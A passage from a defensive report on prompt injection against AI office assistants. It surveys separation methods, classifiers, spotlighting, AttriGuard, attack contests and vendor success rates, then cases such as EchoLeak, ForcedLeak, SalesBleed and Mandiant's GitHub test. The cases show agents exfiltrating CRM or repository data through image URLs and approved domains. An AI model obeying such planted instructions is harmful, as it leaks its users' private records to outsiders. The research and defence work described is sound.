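where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the vectors of trusted and untrusted text lie. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.9, the best possible guesser is wrong 5% of the time.

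The model's first vectors for instructions and emails are certain to overlap, because the two use many of the same words. Attention then adds information about the surrounding text, including the markers, and the paper assumes that some overlap remains in these later vectors. The formula also doesn't establish how large the error is. If TV were 0.9998, the best guesser would be wrong once in 10,000 times, which might be acceptable for a calendar but not for a payroll.

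The paper's security goal is that decisions such as whether to call a tool depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. A model could meet that goal and still obey a clearly worded request from a fraudster, so the goal isn't quite the absence of prompt injection. The proof also doesn't cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, block untrusted text from influencing certain decisions, or leave those decisions to an outside program. So even if the proof is correct, it doesn't refute the reader's objection to Schneier.

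Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to separate instructions from data with StruQ, short for structured queries. A developer submits the two separately, and a program joins them with reserved separators after removing anything in the data that could be mistaken for one. The researchers then trained versions of the open models Llama and Mistral on ordinary examples and on examples with an extra instruction in the data, which the models had to ignore. StruQ stopped nearly all the hand-written attacks they tried, but an automated search for effective strings still succeeded 58% of the time against Llama. The researchers describe StruQ as a first step that is not yet fully secure.

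StruQ resembles a parameterised query only until the text reaches the model. The model still receives a single sequence, and it has learned from examples to respect the separator. *Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (2026) points out that a firm renting a closed model through an API may be unable to retrain it or change its interface. The clerk's firm would have to wait for its vendor. OpenAI has used a related method, the instruction hierarchy, which ranks several roles instead of two. It was still publishing new training material for this method in March 2026, in *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026).

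Later researchers have tried to make the source of a text part of its internal representation, so that the model doesn't have to rely on a marker some distance away. Ye and colleagues list several such projects, including ASIDE and DRIP. They also cite earlier work which found that models trained to separate roles can do well in tests without learning the roles, by using a shortcut such as a passage's position. A good score on familiar attacks is therefore weak evidence of separation. The evidence would be stronger if the probe identified an email as tool output however much it sounded like the user, and if the model also withstood kinds of attack that were absent from its training. To match the parameterised query, the design would also have to ensure that no email, however worded, could cross the boundary.

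David C expects developers to reduce the risk and doubts only that they can remove it, so low attack rates don't refute him. His view would gain support if models built to separate instructions from other text kept obeying reworded attacks. A design that provably kept untrusted text from acting as an instruction, and could still answer questions about that text, would count heavily against his view.

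OpenAI's comparison with scams could still hold despite that. People usually know when an email comes from outside the firm, but some still believe it. To test the comparison, researchers would need a model that reliably tracks sources, and then check whether it still sends the order list to a convincing impostor.

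## How well do filters and training stop planted instructions?

Developers mostly rely on four defences against planted instructions. They scan incoming text with injection classifiers (like the one that missed the EchoLeak email), mark the untrusted parts, train the model to rank its sources of instruction, and check tool calls before they run. Researchers have tested all four since late 2024, and the results depend heavily on whether the attackers could study the defence and try again.

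### How the four defences work

An injection classifier scores each email for how likely it is to contain planted instructions, and the system withholds any email that scores above a chosen threshold. Most published classifiers are small language models that developers trained on a mix of harmless text and known attacks. Microsoft trained its Prompt Shield on a private collection. An LLM judge is a slower alternative that prompts a general-purpose model to check whether the text contains an injection. A third design, TaskTracker, compares a language model's internal vectors before and after the model reads the email, looking for signs that the email has diverted the model from its task.

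False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, and a firm receives a million of them:

1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000 false alarms

If the firm also received ten real attacks and the filter caught them all, its security staff would still have to review about a hundred false alarms for each attack. A more lenient filter setting would let more attacks through.

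Markers take less compute because they need no second model. Spotlighting, which Microsoft uses, puts the emails between delimiters with a random ending that an attacker can't predict. It can also replace every space in the emails with a short random string, so that the mark runs through the whole text. The prompt includes an instruction not to follow commands in text marked this way. Prompt sandwiching is simpler and repeats the user's question after the outside text. The model may still ignore the marks or the repeated question.

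Instruction-ranking training is meant to make the model itself more reliable. In OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, the training examples include conflicts, such as a user asking for a summary of a document that contains other instructions, and the model learns to follow the higher-ranked source. Meta SecAlign, an open model with 70 billion parameters, learned from pairs of answers in which one carried out the user's request and the other carried out the planted instruction. Training made the first kind more likely.

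The fourth defence examines what the agent is about to do rather than what the email looks like. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, March 2026) describes a system of this kind. Suppose the purchasing clerk asks for a summary of a supplier's email, and the model, after reading it, proposes to forward a contract to a stranger. AttriGuard holds the call and runs the same model again with the same request and record of earlier actions, but with a weakened version of the email. A language model produces this version by turning anything resembling code into plain sentences, changing orders into reports of what the text says, and removing the reasons given for doing something.

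If the second run proposes the same call, the original call goes ahead. If it proposes the same tool with different details, another model checks whether the call still fits the clerk's request. If it doesn't propose that tool at all, AttriGuard blocks the call and tells the agent to return to its task. He and colleagues reason that the user's request should be enough to produce a legitimate call, while a call caused only by instructions in the email should disappear in the second run. The weakened text is used only for this comparison, and the agent works from the original email, so the summary loses no detail.

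### A contest on a simulated mailbox

From December 2024 to April 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers invited the public to attack an imitation email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 attempts in two phases, with cash prizes for the best. Each entrant wrote an email, and a simulated user asked the assistant a fixed question about the mailbox. The attack succeeded if the email reached the model, got past the defence and made the model send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox.

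The assistant ran on one of two models from 2024, Microsoft's open Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which had instruction-hierarchy training. Entrants knew which defence they faced and learned after each attempt which stages their email had passed. They could try as often as they liked but never saw the model's answer.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of about 371,000 emails met every condition. The detectors accounted for much of this, flagging all but 3,000 of the roughly 24,000 emails that made the model send exactly the message the attacker wanted. The model tried to send something after 19% of the flagged emails but only 4% of the unflagged ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues think wording mild enough to evade detection is less likely to influence the model. Some of the gap may just come from attempts too feeble to trigger a detector.

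The 1% is calculated over all attempts, including every failed draft, so a firm can learn little from it about an attacker who keeps trying. The table shows the share of teams that eventually beat each defence and how many attempts the successful teams needed. The shares are for the hardest level with GPT-4o-mini, while the attempts are averages over all levels and both models.

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before first success |
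|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (Prompt Shield) | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | not reported |

Results varied widely between teams, and the averages leave out teams that never succeeded. Still, the LLM judge was clearly harder to beat than the text classifier. When the researchers later reran the detectors on about 25,000 emails that had made the model use its sending tool, the judge caught 99.4%, and the better of two classifier versions caught 68%. The classifier had trouble because many attacks read like ordinary work email, including a friendly request from a colleague under pressure from the boss. A judge costs much more to run, since a full-sized model has to read every message.

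For the second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences at once and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. In five weeks, nobody got past the full set of defences with GPT-4o-mini, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that the combination is secure. The attacks that entrants wrote for this phase were also harder to spot, and the same classifier caught only 49% of them. Because so much changed together, we can't tell from the contest which improvement mattered most.

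Replaying the contest's attacks on other models showed that a good score can depend heavily on the test. In earlier tests of a few hundred template-based attacks, fewer than 5% worked on Meta SecAlign, but 32% of the contest's attacks did. The success rate against GPT-5, released in August 2025, rose from at most 0.2% to 23%, even in its high-reasoning setting. Against GPT-4o, it was 58%. No one had tailored these emails to those models. Newer models did better against fresh attacks. Of 500 emails that GPT-5.4 wrote using the contest's techniques, 18% worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. The researchers did not try to improve the emails that failed, so a persistent attacker would probably do better.

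### Attackers who adapt

Most developers test a defence against a fixed list of attacks that predate it. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere instead designed attacks for each of twelve published defences, ten of them against prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, October 2025).

In each of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, tried them on the defended system, scored the results and used the best texts to produce the next batch. One version used a language model to modify earlier attacks. Another used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write better attacks. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

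Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the standard attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for agents, but both failed more than 95% of the time against the adaptive search. Meta SecAlign's failure rate rose from 2% to 96%. StruQ, the training method based on separators, failed in every case tested. The search also got past three of four classifiers more than 90% of the time, including Google's commercial Model Armor, which was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. It got past the fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time. Successful attacks often presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's task required. A classifier strict enough to catch those would also flag a lot of genuine office mail.

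These percentages aren't comparable with the 1% from the mailbox contest, which was the share of all emails that worked. They are the share of tasks for which the search eventually found something that worked, however many drafts it took. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers unlimited computing power and, for the classifiers, the score that each draft received. A stranger emailing the clerk's firm would normally get no such feedback, but he could get some by subscribing to the same assistant and practising on his own mailbox. People had less feedback than the search program, but on a selection of tasks they succeeded on all of them, while the program succeeded on 69%.

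Nasr and colleagues don't conclude that training is useless. Earlier work on image recognition found that training against a fixed set of attacks soon fails, but that generating new attacks during training helps. OpenAI has since tried something like this with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained through self-play, in which attacker and defender improve against each other. The company says its latest models already scored too high on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal further progress.

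He et al. tested AttriGuard, a defence against planted instructions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, models released between December 2024 and mid-2025. None of the standard attacks succeeded. The agents completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks, and the system used about twice as many tokens. The researchers also adapted the attack method from *The Attacker Moves Second*, in which attackers know the defence and can refine their attempts. With Gemini 2.5, 6.6% of these attacks succeeded against AttriGuard, compared with 29.5% to 82% against rival defences that had done well on standard attacks.

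This is the best result against adaptive attacks among the model-based defences here, but it comes from AttriGuard's own designers, He and colleagues. The twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong in their designers' tests. AttriGuard's designers say that it is not provably robust, because outside text still influences the agent's plans.

AttriGuard also checks only tool calls, not the text of answers. In EchoLeak, the data left through an image address in Copilot's answer, so AttriGuard would have had no tool call to block. The designers also excluded cases where the user lets outside text decide what the agent does, for example by asking it to complete a to-do list that an outsider can edit. Together with attacks that work through text alone, these made up 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. Such cases may be more common in a real office than in AgentDojo.

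### The same request in other words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) kept the attacker's goal constant and changed only the wording. Their agent had to summarise a web page while holding a made-up secret that it was told to send only to one trusted server. An attack counted as successful if the agent leaked the secret after reading the altered page but not after reading a clean copy. The paper appeared in August 2026, but the six models it tested date from 2024 or earlier: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and four small open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families.

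GPT-4o resisted ten kinds of fairly obvious attack in all 200 trials, but it leaked the secret in 40% of trials when Rahman and Kim tried variations on one of those attacks. Most of the variations presented the secret as a technical detail that an ordinary request needed. Two of them worked every time, and others never did. GPT-4o-mini leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials but was vulnerable to different wordings, and one variation that always worked on GPT-4o never worked on the smaller model.

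Small changes in wording had large effects. Five paraphrases of one of the strongest attacks succeeded between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. Rahman and Kim calculate that an attacker who already has a working attack and tries three paraphrases of it has about a 96% chance of success. When they wrote thirteen pages from scratch around new pretexts, all 130 trials failed. A working attack therefore has some value to criminals, who can easily reword it once somebody has found it.

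Rahman and Kim also removed the agent's orders to protect the secret. The rewritten attacks succeeded 38% of the time without the orders and 32% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The attacks seem to have worked because the model treated the planted request as part of its job, not because they overcame a refusal. This resembles the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. A stricter order not to transmit the secret "in any form" stopped every attack in 120 trials, but 49% succeeded when the order listed particular forms instead of using that phrase.

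A separate judge did much better than the agent. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o-mini only to decide whether a page asked for a secret, and it flagged all 80 malicious pages and none of the clean ones. In the mailbox contest, too, the judge was the strongest single detector. Rahman and Kim treat their judge's perfect score as an upper limit because its prompt described exactly the kind of attack it would face and nobody tried to fool it.

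When used as the agent, an earlier, smaller SecAlign model refused a standard attack in all 20 trials but leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials with the new wordings. Its training had covered text answers, not tool use, which may be why the protection didn't carry over.

ChatGPT itself never leaked a synthetic secret in 48 valid trials, although wordings from the same family had worked on GPT-4o up to 100% of the time through the API. OpenAI may have been using a different model, a filter on web pages or a stricter system prompt, and an outsider can't tell which. A firm therefore has to test the product it uses, because results for the underlying model may overstate the product's risk, or could understate it if the product gives the model extra tools.

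### What developers report

Some developers publish attack success rates in a system card, a document describing a new model's tests. These rates depend on the setting as much as on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt on a system with a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. VentureBeat also gives results for its successor, Opus 4.8, against an adaptive attack tool from Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several developers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and a chart quoted by Schneier on Security cover two other Claude models on Gray Swan's own benchmarks.

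| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| | The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May 2026 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 1 | 7.0% |
| | The same, with added safeguards | 1 | 2.1% |
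| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | 0.2% |
| | | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | 20.0% |

The tests differ, so the table can't show a precise trend. However, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were tested on the same Gray Swan benchmark, where Opus 4.8 failed 5.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI published scores for the model on 7 October 2026 of 97.13% for indirect injection and 99.99% for direct injection. The first score implies that almost 3% of the indirect attacks worked. It is a single pass rate, so it can't be compared with the results for 15 attempts, and it doesn't show how well the model would resist an attacker who adapts.

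Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which went online in late 2026, allows a fairer comparison because one company ran all the tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The rate for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64.7%, according to Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A firm that switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose most of its protection without changing anything else.

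Gray Swan takes its attacks from public contests. These are stronger than template attacks, but existing attacks are still easier to resist than a person working on one particular model. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one such contest, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to hijack agents without the user noticing, and succeeded against all 13 of the leading models tested. The technical paper (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so these developers almost certainly know about the result.

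### Repeated attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate, which Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker, as a "meaningful risk". Email makes it easy to see why. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each planted instruction has a 1% chance of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker could make 100 attempts by sending one email to each of 100 employees.

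Real attempts aren't independent, however. If they were, a 4.7% success rate on one attempt against Opus 4.5 would imply 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The single-attempt rate is an average over easy and hard cases, and repetition does little in the hard ones. In the extreme case, if an attack always worked on 1% of tasks and never on the rest, a hundred attempts at a task would be no more likely to succeed than one.

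The formula can also be too optimistic because it assumes that the hundredth attempt is no better than the first, whereas the entrants in Microsoft's contest learned from their failures. A single-attempt rate is therefore not enough for a buyer. A system card is most useful when it gives the rate after many attempts by someone who can adapt, in the setting where the firm will use the model.

### Is 95% a failing grade?

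Willison is deeply suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because "in web application security 95% is very much a failing grade". Web developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, so they have no reason to accept a filter that misses one attempt in twenty. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 14 emails has a better than even chance of getting at least one past such a filter.

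The usual argument for filters is that they make attacks harder, even though no one offers a complete fix for planted instructions in language models. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every detector they tried, still call detectors a useful but limited layer of defence, because detectors are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attackers. Microsoft combines Prompt Shields with spotlighting and hardened system prompts, and the mailbox contest gives some support for combining defences. With all the defences running, 17% of teams succeeded at the hardest level, compared with 32% against the best single defence.

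Layers of defense add less protection when the same attacks fool all of them. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and the model obeys 2%, only one attack in a thousand gets through, assuming that emails that fool the filter are no more likely than others to fool the model. In the mailbox contest, emails that evaded detection were usually less effective at getting the model to obey, which helps the defender. *The Attacker Moves Second* used an adaptive search to find texts that fooled both the detectors and the model, and it succeeded even when several detectors ran at once.

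Making attacks take more effort is a reasonable defence against criminals who send the same email to thousands of firms, because most will move on if it fails. It works less well against an attacker determined to get into one particular firm. The teams that beat the LLM judge in Microsoft's contest needed an average of 506 attempts, which might take a person weeks but an automated program much less time. Sending that many emails to one company would probably attract attention, but an attacker who has practised on their own copy of the assistant may need to send only a few.

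Willison's objection is strongest when a vendor cites the filter as the reason it is safe to connect private records to outside mail. The first malicious email that gets past the filter can then reach everything the assistant can. The same filter is much easier to justify on an assistant with access to little sensitive data.

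## Whose permissions does the assistant use?

An assistant can leak only the data it can open, which depends on whose permissions it uses. Many assistants, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, use the permissions of the employee who asks the question. Others run under their own account. In both cases, an outsider whose text steers the model can benefit from permissions that nobody gave him. This problem is older than language models, and its usual name, the confused deputy problem, comes from an accident on a shared computer in the 1970s.

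### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy tells what he calls a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging notes. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and kept them in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file in that directory.

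The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer found out the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to write his debugging notes. The operating system would have stopped him from writing to that file himself. But the compiler had a valid licence, so the operating system let it overwrite the billing records with the notes.

Hardy had trouble finding anyone to blame. The code that wrote the notes was correct until somebody added the licence for the statistics. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in the system directory, since some customers might have a right to use one. It couldn't refuse just the billing file by name either, because the directory held other sensitive files and would gain more. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and the customer's permissions, and no way to indicate which one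 it was using for a particular file. This made it a confused deputy, a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone who lacks it.

The access check in an office assistant has a similar gap. It is based on who is asking, which file they want and what they want to do with it. These are the same whether the purchasing clerk or a line in a supplier's email prompted the assistant to open a contract, so the check gives the same result.

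The obvious fix is to add a fourth fact: who wrote the text that prompted the request. A compiler could supply this because it stores the file name a customer typed separately from the one its programmer chose. But a language model produces each request from its whole context, so there may be no single sentence that caused it. AttriGuard, the defence that runs the model a second time with a weakened email, tries to work out the cause afterwards but does not claim to always succeed.

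### Borrowed permissions and service accounts

Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions protects a firm quite well from its own staff. A clerk can't use Copilot to read the directors' salaries if she couldn't open the file herself. This limit protects much less against an outsider, who has no permissions of his own but can use the clerk's if the model follows instructions in his email.

The Hacker News describes a flaw that Miggo Security found in Google Calendar. The attacker sent an employee a meeting invitation with instructions in its description. When the employee later asked Gemini, Google's assistant, an ordinary question about the week's meetings, Gemini summarised the private ones and wrote the summary into a new calendar event. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could read that event. The employee was allowed to read those meetings and create events, so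 a permission check would not have stopped either step. Google has since fixed the flaw.

The alternative is a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person. An agent that sorts enquiries overnight or answers visitors to a website usually needs one, because no employee is signed in. The system then checks what the account is allowed to do. If the account can open every personnel file, the clerk may be able to learn the directors' salaries by asking the agent, unless its software separately checks her own permissions. This is nearly the same as Hardy's accident, except that the person making the request is a curious employee instead of a customer.

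| | Assistant uses the clerk's permissions | Assistant uses a service account |
|---|---|---|
| What an outsider's text can reach | Anything the clerk can open, as far as the assistant's tools allow | Anything the account can open, as far as the assistant's tools allow |
| What the clerk can gain for herself | Nothing new | Files closed to her, if the account has wider access than she does |
| When the damage is greatest | The employee is senior | The account has broad default permissions |

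Neither a service account nor the user's own account is safer in general. A service account that can read only one price list exposes far less than an account that can read the finance director's mailbox. But someone has to decide how narrow the service account's access should be, and the easiest choice is often to accept the access the vendor set up.

### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, essentially a database of a firm's customers, contacts and deals. Its Agentforce platform lets firms run agents on that database. A feature called Web-to-Lead puts an enquiry form on a firm's public website and saves each submission as a lead, a record of a possible customer. Anyone on the internet can therefore create a record that an agent will later read.

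In July 2025, the security company Noma found a way to exploit this and named it ForcedLeak. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) reports that the researchers first asked an agent a general-knowledge question unrelated to Salesforce. It answered, which suggested to them that its limits were loose. They then chose the enquiry form's description field because it accepted enough text for multi-step instructions.

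The planted lead did nothing until an employee asked the agent to deal with it, the kind of request sales staff make every day. The agent did what the employee asked and also followed the instructions in the description. It searched the CRM for information on other leads and put the results into the address of an image. Loading the image sent the data to a server the researchers controlled.

Salesforce allowed its pages to load content only from a list of domains, which should have blocked the image, but one domain on the list had expired. The Hacker News (2025) reports that anyone could have bought it for as little as $5. Noma considered this discovery essential because the data could not otherwise have left. Ravia of Aim Labs called ForcedLeak a variant of EchoLeak aimed at Salesforce.

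Apart from the expired domain, the software largely enforced the rules it had. The form accepted an enquiry from the public, the employee could read leads, and the agent could query the database. But no rule limited the agent to the lead it was working on. Noma listed "insufficient restrictions on query scope and context" among the causes.

Salesforce's main fix was meant to stop data from leaving the system. It recovered the domain, and on 8 September 2025 it began to enforce Trusted URLs, an allowlist for the web addresses in an agent's output. PromptArmor, a company that studies the security of AI products, explains that the software replaces any address not on the list with a fixed placeholder, so the browser has nothing to request. Salesforce described the control as protection "after a successful prompt injection". That description was realistic, but with this approach the safety of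 the customer records depended heavily on one filter.

### SalesBleed

A year later, another security company, Zenity, got past the filter. Its attack, SalesBleed, became public on 24 September 2026 and also started with the public enquiry form. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* ("One malicious lead against the whole CRM") that the agent stayed within the permissions of the employee who asked it to process the lead. Those permissions covered the Accounts table, which holds existing customers, as well as Leads.

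The filter mishandled some domain endings and special character sequences, so a web address on the attacker's domain could stay in the agent's output. The agent put company names, deal sizes and email addresses into the web address of an image, and the browser sent the data out when it tried to load the image. Infosecurity Magazine describes the method as "DNS-based", which would mean that the data could leave when a computer looked up the attacker's domain name. In either case the employee didn't have to click anything. After the request had gone out, she might even see a notice that security policy had blocked the content.

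Zenity chose modest data for its demonstration, but wrote in its report, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, that the instructions could have asked for "anything the subagent's Query Records tool can reach". In a typical installation, this includes accounts and contacts.

Zenity found two further problems in Slack, the workplace chat service that Salesforce owns. Slack automatically fetches web pages to preview links, so a link in the agent's message was enough to send data out. The agent could also reply in staff discussions without asking the employee first, and the reply didn't make clear who had prompted it. An outsider could have used this to send phishing messages, which try to trick people into revealing passwords, through an agent that staff trusted. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* mentions an earlier demonstration in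 which Zenity used planted CRM entries to redirect customer contacts to an attacker's domain. Permission to change records or post messages can therefore be as useful to an attacker as permission to read.

The malicious lead also stayed in the database, so after the attacker had filled in the form just once, every new question about the lead gave the instructions another chance to work.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine says Salesforce fixed the filter on 18 August, and Antipov reports that Zenity confirmed the fix on 19 August. By 21 September, Zenity had confirmed that the whole chain no longer worked, and risky actions in Slack now need the user's approval by default. These repairs are useful, but neither report mentions a change to what an agent can query while it handles a stranger's enquiry.

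### Default identities in Google's Vertex AI

Google's Vertex AI is a platform on which firms build and run their own models and agents. To make it work, Google creates service accounts that can reach the customer's stored data. Google calls these accounts "service agents", but they are not AI models. Shparaga and Hasson, of the security company XM Cyber, reported in *Double Agent* (January 2026) that people with minor permissions in a firm's cloud project could take over two of these accounts.

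One route went through Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs a firm's agents. A person with permission to update an agent could add their own code to one of its tools. The next time someone used the tool, the code ran on the agent's machine and could collect the service account's access token, a temporary login key. The person could then use the token to read every chat session, the agents' stored memories and potentially sensitive files in the project's storage.

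The other route involved Ray, a software library that spreads large computations over many machines. Google offers a read-only role called Viewer, which a firm might give to someone who only needs to see what is running. But the control panel gave viewers a link to a command line with full administrator rights on a Ray cluster's main machine. From there, they could take a token that let them read and write files and databases across the project. Google had limited the token's scope, so they couldn't use it to change other people's permissions.

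Shparaga and Hasson report that Google replied that the services were "working as intended", though it also passed the findings to its product team. The reply is easier to defend for Agent Engine than for Ray. A developer who is allowed to replace an agent's code can presumably make the agent do whatever its account allows, so a firm should treat permission to update the agent as equivalent to that access. Shparaga and Hasson object that the developer gains permissions he didn't need for the update. The reply is hard to accept for Ray, since few administrators would expect a role called Viewer to include permission to alter data.

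An outsider couldn't carry out either attack with an email alone. He would first need an account in the firm's project, perhaps one stolen from a contractor. The findings still show how much an agent's default account can reach if someone gains control of the agent.

*Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, supports this with a separate experiment. Unit 42 deployed a malicious agent and extracted the token of the same Agent Engine account. The token gave it read access to all the data in the project's storage, regardless of the agent's intended job. The token also nominally covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but those services require a second permission that Google doesn't grant by default, so the token couldn't access them.

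Google revised its documentation after Unit 42's report and recommends that customers replace the default account with their own account, with only the permissions the agent needs. This is good advice, but customers have to know that the default account exists and work out which permissions the agent needs. If a firm skips this step, its agent runs with the default account's broad permissions.

### An approved website and the wrong account

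Mandiant, a security consultancy owned by Google, attacks companies' systems at their request to find weaknesses. Its *AI risk and resilience* (2026) warns that one poisoned data source can let an intruder act through a trusted agent. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes a Mandiant test of an assistant that managed a company's code repositories and the automated systems that build software from them.

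The testers told the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test. They gave it a login key for their own repository on GitHub, a website for storing code. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to the testers' account. The company's network rules didn't prevent this, because GitHub was an approved domain.

This was direct prompt injection, since the testers gave the assistant the instructions themselves. An outsider would have to put similar instructions in something the assistant reads. The test doesn't show how often that would work, but it does show how two valid permissions can together allow a theft. The assistant's own access let it read the internal code, and the testers' key let it write to their account. The network rule allowed access to all of GitHub, not just the company's account.

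### Leaks that need no attacker

An assistant can also expose data when everyone involved is honest. Suppose in 2019 a personnel manager shared a folder of salary reviews with the whole company because it was quicker than listing the three colleagues who needed it. Nobody noticed because other employees had no reason to look for the folder. Years later, the clerk asks Copilot what the firm usually pays purchasing staff. Copilot retrieves everything relevant that she has permission to view, including the salary reviews.

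The access check worked correctly here, but the sharing setting is wrong. Before the assistant was introduced, the folder had some protection because people had to know where it was or guess the right search words. An assistant that searches by meaning removes most of that protection. The old mistake also lets an attacker try to reach the salary reviews by planting an email in any employee's inbox.

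The remedy is to find and correct such settings, which is slow, unglamorous work. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns*, Jurgen Kutscher, who heads Mandiant's consulting business, describes companies that worry about new threats such as model poisoning while "forgetting the most basic security controls".

Even a firm that sets permissions carefully depends on the provider's software to apply its other rules. Many firms label certain emails confidential and set a policy to stop Copilot from processing them. In early 2026, Microsoft acknowledged that a coding error had led Copilot Chat to summarise labelled emails in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders despite such policies. Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, which is plausible because people can normally read their own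 drafts. But the firms had set the policy because they didn't want the assistant to process this text, whoever was asking. Once a confidential draft is in the assistant's context, instructions in a stranger's email can also refer to it.

### Narrower permissions for each task

If the clerk can open 40,000 files and answering her question about the supplier's prices requires only six, an assistant with all her permissions exposes the other 39,994 unnecessarily. The natural remedy is to give the assistant access only to what the task requires. Hardy's colleagues tried something similar after they lost the billing records, and his account of the difficulties is still useful.

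They first added a command that let the compiler state which of its two authorities it was using. If the compiler then tried to write debugging notes to the billing file on the customer's authority, the request would fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and files weren't the only things that required permission. The general rules for opening a file had also been growing more complicated. Each new exception made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction "broke other legitimate programs". The last version Hardy wrote down combined its conditions with fourteen "ands" and "ors".

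He came to prefer capabilities. A capability is a reference to one particular thing, such as a file, combined with the right to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his notes file instead of typing its name. The customer couldn't do the same with the billing file, because he wouldn't have a capability for it.

Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends the same approach for AI agents. For the clerk's question, the assistant's software could give the model capabilities for the contract, the invoices and the supplier's emails, and withdraw them once the model had answered. An email could still contain an instruction to fetch the payroll, but the model couldn't open it.

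Someone or something has to choose those files, however. If the model chooses after it has read the supplier's email, the email can influence the choice. If the clerk chooses, she has to do the searching she wanted the assistant to do. Software could choose from her question alone, before any outside text enters the context. This would work for a question about one supplier's prices, but much less well for a request to deal with her inbox, because nobody knows which files that request needs until something has read the emails.

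Agentforce is the clearest example of how narrower permissions make an assistant less useful. A firm could restrict the agent that handles new enquiries to the lead it is handling, and an attack like SalesBleed would then collect only what the attacker had typed. But the agent could no longer tell a salesperson that the enquirer's company is already a customer, or that a colleague is negotiating with it, and this may be the main reason she uses the agent. A compromise would be a small fixed program that looks up one company and returns only the name of its account manager. The firm would need one for every common question, and staff would have to look up the other answers themselves.

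Hardy is more optimistic about the overhead. He reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller than the ones they replaced and ran fast, though his company sold such a system, so he had an interest in the result. He also warns that some systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained. Most firms would be in that position, since they already have years of accumulated sharing settings and can't start again.

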